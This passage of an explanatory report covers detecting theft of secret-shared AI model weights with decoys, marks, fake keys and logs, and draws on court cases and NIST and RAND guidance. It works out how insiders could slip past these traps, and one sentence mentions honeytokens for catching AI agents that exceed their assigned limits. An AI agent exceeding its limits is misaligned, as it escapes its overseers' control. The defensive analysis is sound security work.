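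Some schemes require the accused to take part in the trial. In *Anonymous Fingerprinting with Direct Non-Repudiation*, Pfitzmann and Sadeghi (2000) point out this drawback in an earlier scheme for anonymous buyers and consider trials in which the seller's evidence is enough by itself. An owner would need such evidence if a host had gone out of business or refused to cooperate.

### Planted evidence in court

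Coleen Rooney posted false Instagram stories as bait, visible only to Rebekah Vardy's account. But Vardy said her agent might have leaked them, Press Gazette reports, so the High Court still had to decide who was responsible. Its official summary of the judgment, *Rebekah Vardy -v- Coleen Rooney* (2022), lists eight posts that Vardy had a part in leaking. Two of Rooney's three false stories are on the list, but the one about returning to television is not, even though the Sun had printed it.

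Rooney won only on the defence of truth. The judge rejected her public interest defence, in particular because she had given Vardy no chance to respond before publishing the accusation. If the trap had led Rooney to the wrong person, she would probably have lost.

The trap can also be disputed. Rippling's letter to its rival Deel included a fabricated screenshot of a message from one of Rippling's own executives, according to ArcaMax's account of the lawsuit. Daily Journal's *Deel seeks sanctions over Rippling's 'honeypot' spy trap* (2026) reports that Deel asked the court in September to punish Rippling and its top lawyer, arguing that a deliberately misleading letter breaks the professional rules for lawyers. The same complaint would be harder to make about a decoy share, which sits in storage and deceives only people who go looking for it. But an owner who plans to send bait to a suspect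 should get legal advice first.

Besides the trap and the suspicious searches, Rippling also had an email that Deel had sent the employee, Keith O'Brien, according to FindLaw. O'Brien later confessed to spying for money, as Morse (2025) reports, and the search log could not have shown that anyone paid him.

### What to preserve before confronting anyone

O'Brien destroyed evidence before he began to cooperate, smashing his phone with an axe and dumping it in a drain, according to Calcalist's *Deel ‘spy’ avoids punishment as Irish court targets company’s CEO*. An Irish judge found that he had "blatantly" breached court orders, but did not punish him because he had later helped Rippling's lawyers. In the Rooney case, Vardy's agent lost her phone at sea in the same month that a court ordered its inspection, according to The Independent's *Six key points from the ‘Wagatha Christie’ judgement*.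 The judge concluded that Vardy and her agent had deliberately lost their original messages, and inferred that the missing material would have supported Rooney. An owner can't count on a similar inference if Northgate simply deletes its logs every 90 days.

The owner should therefore secure the evidence before any suspect hears of the match. It should save an untouched copy of the stolen model, publish the copy's hash, and record where and how it found the files and who has handled them since. An outside expert should download the model if possible, since Northgate could otherwise say that the owner made the copy itself. The expert should also rerun the test for every host, using the committed list.

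At Northgate, the useful records include login, storage and network logs, door records, backups, and the memory of running machines, which a restart would erase. None of the five administrators should collect these records. Northgate's head of security might do it, or the owner might need a court order. The owner must also keep its own records of who could read the original weights and the list of marks, because without them it can't answer an accusation that it framed someone.

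Replacing the shares immediately could destroy some of this evidence, but the owner should still do so if a decoy sets off an alarm before the thieves have every share. If the owner has found a recovered model, the theft is already complete, so taking a day to copy logs first usually does little further harm.

The owner should then present the match to Northgate and its administrators before accusing anyone in public, because one of them may know about a backup that ended up on Redwell's server.

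## Which share thefts would the tripwires catch, and which would they miss?

Suppose an owner sets every kind of trap at once. Two hosts store shares of 20 of its models, run a public service on the newest three and keep the rest in reserve. The owner has marked every share and keeps the list of marks offline. Each host also stores ten decoy shares that look exactly like the real ones. Every decoy has a partner at the other host, and the two add up to an open-weight model. All the files have random names, so nobody can match files across the hosts by name.

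Beside the shares, each host has a configuration file with a fake AWS key unique to that host, supposedly for a storage account that holds newer weights. Amazon logs any attempt to use the key. Each host's storage system sends its record of opened files directly to a machine that the owner runs.

With only two hosts, the marks can't show which one leaked, but they can show whether the leak came from the shares. The owner's original weights carry no marks, so an unmarked stolen copy probably came from the owner's own offices. The owner replaces both the shares and the marks every month so that a match also dates the theft.

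### Six thefts

The table shows which signals the owner could expect. The last three rows cover what the administrators do with the model after copying the shares.

| Theft | Touch signal | Use signal | Appearance signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider enters one host with stolen credentials | Likely: 72% for three files taken at random | Likely, if the outsider tries the fake key | None from one share |
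| An employee browses one host's storage | 72% for three files taken at random, 14% if the employee recognises nine of the ten decoys | Unlikely | None from one share |
| Administrators at both hosts copy only the shares in use | None | None | None yet |
| They use the model in private | None | None | None |
| They sell or publish the weights | None | None | Strong, if the owner obtains the weights |
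| They run a public service on the model | None | None | Possible, from the model's answers |

The percentages assume that copying a decoy always raises an alarm and that the alarm always reaches the owner.

An outsider is the easiest thief to catch, because the fake key works as a tripwire even if the file log fails. The thieves in hrbrmstr's honeypots began each run with a request meant to detect traps, then took the fake keys anyway. But an outsider who steals a serving administrator's credentials can look up which files the service loads, as the administrator could, so the key might be the only trap left.

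The browsing employee has little reason to try the key. They also have nothing worth publishing unless they find someone with the matching share, because one share alone is only noise.

Administrators who copy only the shares in use never open a decoy. If they then run the model in private, the owner learns nothing, because running it requires no contact with the owner. RAND, a US research organisation, points out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that someone with stolen weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture to use them, and may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. RAND put the cost of the computing at under half a cent per thousand tokens.

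Someone might still detect the theft by noticing the thief's behaviour. RAND cites a US Department of Defense finding that in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. But that figure covers only thieves who were caught, and the rate is probably lower among those who got away.

Publication is much easier to detect. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. An owner can test a published copy for marks, which thieves would have to ruin the model to remove, but the test can't undo the leak.

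A private sale is harder to detect, because somebody has to give the owner a copy, though part of the model may be enough. Suppose a seller offers part of a marked layer as proof, with noise ten times as large as the marks. A sample with 4,900 marked positions would score √4,900 / 10 = 7 standard deviations, the threshold suggested earlier. An owner posing as a buyer could therefore confirm the theft, if the sample comes from a marked layer.

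If the thieves open a public service, the owner can question the model and check its answers for marks. A website that forwards its visitors' questions to the hosts would also give marked answers, but the owner can test for this by pausing the hosts' service for ten minutes, perhaps during maintenance. If the website keeps answering new questions in the same way during the pause, it almost certainly has its own copy. Monthly marks also help, because a website whose answers still carry the March marks in July can't be forwarding questions to the current service.

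### Two thefts, two chances of an alarm

Since the thieves need both shares, they have to get past the traps twice. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the chances of an alarm at the two hosts, and the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one alarm is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂).

If two thieves, one at each host, each take three files at random, each has a 72% chance of setting off an alarm, and the chance of an alarm from at least one host is 1 − 0.28² = 92%. If each thief recognises nine of the ten decoys, the chance falls to 3/21, or 14%, at each host and 1 − (18/21)² = 27% overall. If both thieves are fully informed administrators, the chance is zero. If only one is fully informed and the other picks at random, it is 72%.

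The thefts are independent only if the thieves can't match files by name, so the owner gives the files random names. If matching files had the same name at both hosts, the second thief would copy the partners of the files the first had taken. Either both sets would contain a decoy or neither would, so the chance that at least one set contains a decoy would stay at 72%.

Random names also make it harder for thieves to get matching shares of a real model. Two people who each take three of 30 files blindly have only about a 19% chance of succeeding. They will usually have to go back for more, and each visit could set off an alarm.

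An informed administrator at one host could help an accomplice at the other by sending a few bytes of the real share. The accomplice could then read the same few bytes of each file until one fits. But the accomplice would have only a 1 in 11 chance of reading the real share before any of the ten decoys, so an intact log would record a decoy being read about 91% of the time.

An alarm at the first host is more useful than one at the second, because the thieves don't yet have a model. If the thefts happen a week apart, 72 points of the 92% come before the second theft, while the owner still has time to prevent the loss. The other 20 points come while the thieves are copying the second share. Copying 800 gigabytes at one gigabit per second takes about an hour and 47 minutes, so even this alarm could be in time if somebody reacts at once.

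The owner can make a stolen share useless by refreshing both shares without touching the original weights. For example, the shares 200 and 93 add up to 37 modulo 256. The owner draws a random number, say 14, adds it to the first share and subtracts it from the second. The new shares, 214 and 79, still add up to 37. A thief who holds the old 200 and later steals the new 79 gets 23 instead of 37.

The owner has to shut the thief out before replacing the shares, or the thief will copy the new share too. The hosts also have to delete every backup of the old shares. If the 93 survives on a forgotten disk, the thief could still combine it with the stolen 200 to recover the weight.

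### What NIST and RAND recommend

Official guidance covers both kinds of trap, though not specifically for secret-shared weights. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalogue of security measures, or "controls", published by the US standards agency NIST, includes two that are relevant here.

Under NIST's control SC-26, "Decoys", organisations detect, deflect and study attacks by including components designed to be the target. Open Security Architecture's *SC-26 Decoys* reproduces NIST's advice to isolate decoys, so that malicious code can't spread from them, and to consider asking a lawyer first. NIST called the control "Honeypots" until the fifth revision of its catalogue.

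That revision also added SI-20, "Tainting". According to The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 SI-20*, organisations following this control embed data or capabilities in a system to find out whether anyone has improperly removed data from it. Open Security Architecture's *SI-20 Tainting* gives NIST's examples, which include false or hidden data that the organisation can later look for in public sources, and software that "calls home" from a stolen file. A marked share is hidden data and gives an appearance signal. The fake key also fits SI-20's purpose and gives a use signal.

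Both controls appear to be optional. NIST sets baselines, or minimum lists of controls, for low-, moderate- and high-stakes federal systems, but *SC-26*, a summary by the security company UpGuard, lists no baseline for the decoy control.

RAND's guidance on securing model weights describes five levels of security, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the last. It recommends honeypots from level 3, which covers criminal groups and insiders. Its example is a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee has access to, with an alert if anyone opens the files. Most employees would not know which honeypots are in use. RAND adds that honeypots are controversial and that "many experts believe them to be ineffective".

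Both sides may be right about different thieves. A fake copy on a forgotten server could catch the outsider listed in the table, and perhaps the browsing employee, because both have to search. The administrators who run the service would have no reason to access it.

RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at level 3, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. The decoys and the file log both fail against an administrator who can take a disk snapshot, so they count as one layer at most. Amazon's record of the fake key is separate, but it reveals a theft only if somebody tries the key.

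Other measures at level 3 would do more about the administrators. One would let researchers run any code on the weights but limit how much data can leave the machine, for example to 400 kilobytes an hour. Copying an 800-gigabyte share at that speed would take about 228 years. Thieves don't need the whole share, however, and RAND advises assuming that they would take only four bits per weight. They can shrink a share in a similar way by dropping the highest and lowest bits of each number, because weights are small and models tolerate rounding. This leaves about one byte in eight, which would still take more than 28 years to copy.

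A limit like this is harder to apply to share hosts, which have to exchange data with each other whenever they multiply hidden numbers. The owner could exempt that connection and restrict all the others. But the colluding administrators control both ends of it, and its normal messages look random, so one administrator could hide parts of a share among them. The owner would have to check whether the hosts exchanged more data than the number of questions could explain.

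RAND's later report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers research secrets instead of weights, but comes closer to describing a marked share. It recommends unique markers in each user's or team's copy of critical data, and canary traps by name. One of its examples is a slightly altered training recipe, which the company would then look for outside authorised channels. Both measures belong to level 4, which concerns state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies. The report's benchmarks are not a formal standard.

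Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also suggest two measures that could help against trusted administrators. One is to write security logs to media that nobody can erase or overwrite, which protects past entries but can't record what an administrator has kept out of the log. The other is to require people in powerful roles to take holidays and rotate duties, so that a colleague covers their work and may notice something odd.

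### What AI companies say they do

In May 2025, Anthropic listed honeypots among its measures for detecting threats to model weights, in a single sentence without details. In the same document, Anthropic says its protections are meant to stop "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process weights, but not "sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it. This is almost exactly the distinction between the browsing employee and the administrators in the table.

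Anthropic also requires anyone who needs access to the weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. It has begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which it describes as a preliminary and more experimental control.

If both hosts required a second person's approval, and the approver looked carefully, the thieves might need four recruits instead of two. If each person they approach has a 20% chance of reporting them, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8² = 36% with two people and 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59% with four. The 20% is a guess, but unlike a decoy, being reported by a recruit doesn't depend on the administrators making a mistake about files.

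Interest in decoys has grown in 2026, mostly because of attacks that use AI. Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) reports that OpenAI made deception one of its few recommendations at the Black Hat security conference in August, and that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, advised companies to adopt decoys in the short term against attacks at the level of Anthropic's Mythos model. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs* also mentions OpenAI's advice. Thinkst and Tracebit both sell decoys, so they have an interest in publicising this advice. Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (December 2026) describes using honeytokens to detect and stop AI agents that exceed their assigned limits.

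### Keeping the traps working

The decoys take up a modest amount of storage, 8 terabytes at each host for ten decoys of 800 gigabytes. Replacing all 30 files means sending 24 terabytes to each host, which takes a little over five hours at ten gigabits per second. The marks in a copy stolen in March can be read only with the March list, so the owner also has to keep every month's list for as long as a stolen copy might turn up, which could be years after the service has retired the model.

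Decoys can also cause accidents. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-172*, which summarises NIST's advice on protecting sensitive data from advanced attackers, says organisations should plan false material so that it doesn't catch authorised users. Suppose both hosts lose their serving machines and somebody restores the wrong files. Mismatched files would make the service produce garbage, which staff would notice at once, but with a matched pair of decoys the service would run normally on the wrong model. The owner could catch the mistake by asking the restored service a few questions with known answers before reopening it.

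The people who handle such accidents need to know about the decoys, which conflicts with keeping them secret. UpGuard's *SI-20* advises companies to record in their security plan which components carry hidden indicators, and says that tainting requires cooperation between security engineers, data managers and the incident response team. RAND would keep most employees from knowing. An owner can partly meet both needs by mentioning the decoys in the plan but listing the files elsewhere, with a separate list and a different person responsible for each host. If one list leaks, the thieves still have to guess at the other host, where the chance of an alarm remains 72%.

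False alarms are likely to far outnumber real ones. If each of the 20 decoys has a 1% chance per year of being triggered by accident, as assumed earlier, together they would cause 0.2 false alarms a year, or one every five years. If there is also a 1% chance per year that somebody attempts a theft, and the traps catch 72% of attempts, the owner can expect 0.0072 real alarms a year, or about one for every 28 false alarms.

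This is tolerable if each alarm takes only a few days to investigate. At $20,000 each, false alarms would cost $4,000 a year on average. It would be much worse if the owner suspended an administrator or shut down the service after every alarm. Staff who have seen several false alarms may also start to ignore them, and an insider could encourage this by opening a decoy on purpose, blaming the backup software and watching what happens.

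Two hosts help the owner judge which alarms are serious. If each host has 0.1 false alarms a year, independently of the other, both will have one within the same seven days only about once in 2,600 years. One alarm might justify refreshing the shares and quietly checking the logs, while alarms at both hosts in the same week would justify treating them as a theft. The owner should first check for a common cause, such as a new version of a virus scanner installed on both hosts that week.

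A broken alarm is harder to notice than a false one, because a year without alerts looks the same whether the traps work or not. The owner can ask an outside auditor to open a random decoy every month and check that the alert arrives. RAND recommends hiring experts to attack the system and giving them employee credentials so that they can imitate an insider. Such a team could simulate the thefts in the table, and the owner could then replace the assumed 72% detection rate with a measured one. Ten attempts would give only a rough estimate, because if seven set off an alarm, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 89%. The team would need a current administrator's access for some attempts, because ordinary employee credentials would let it test only the easier thefts.
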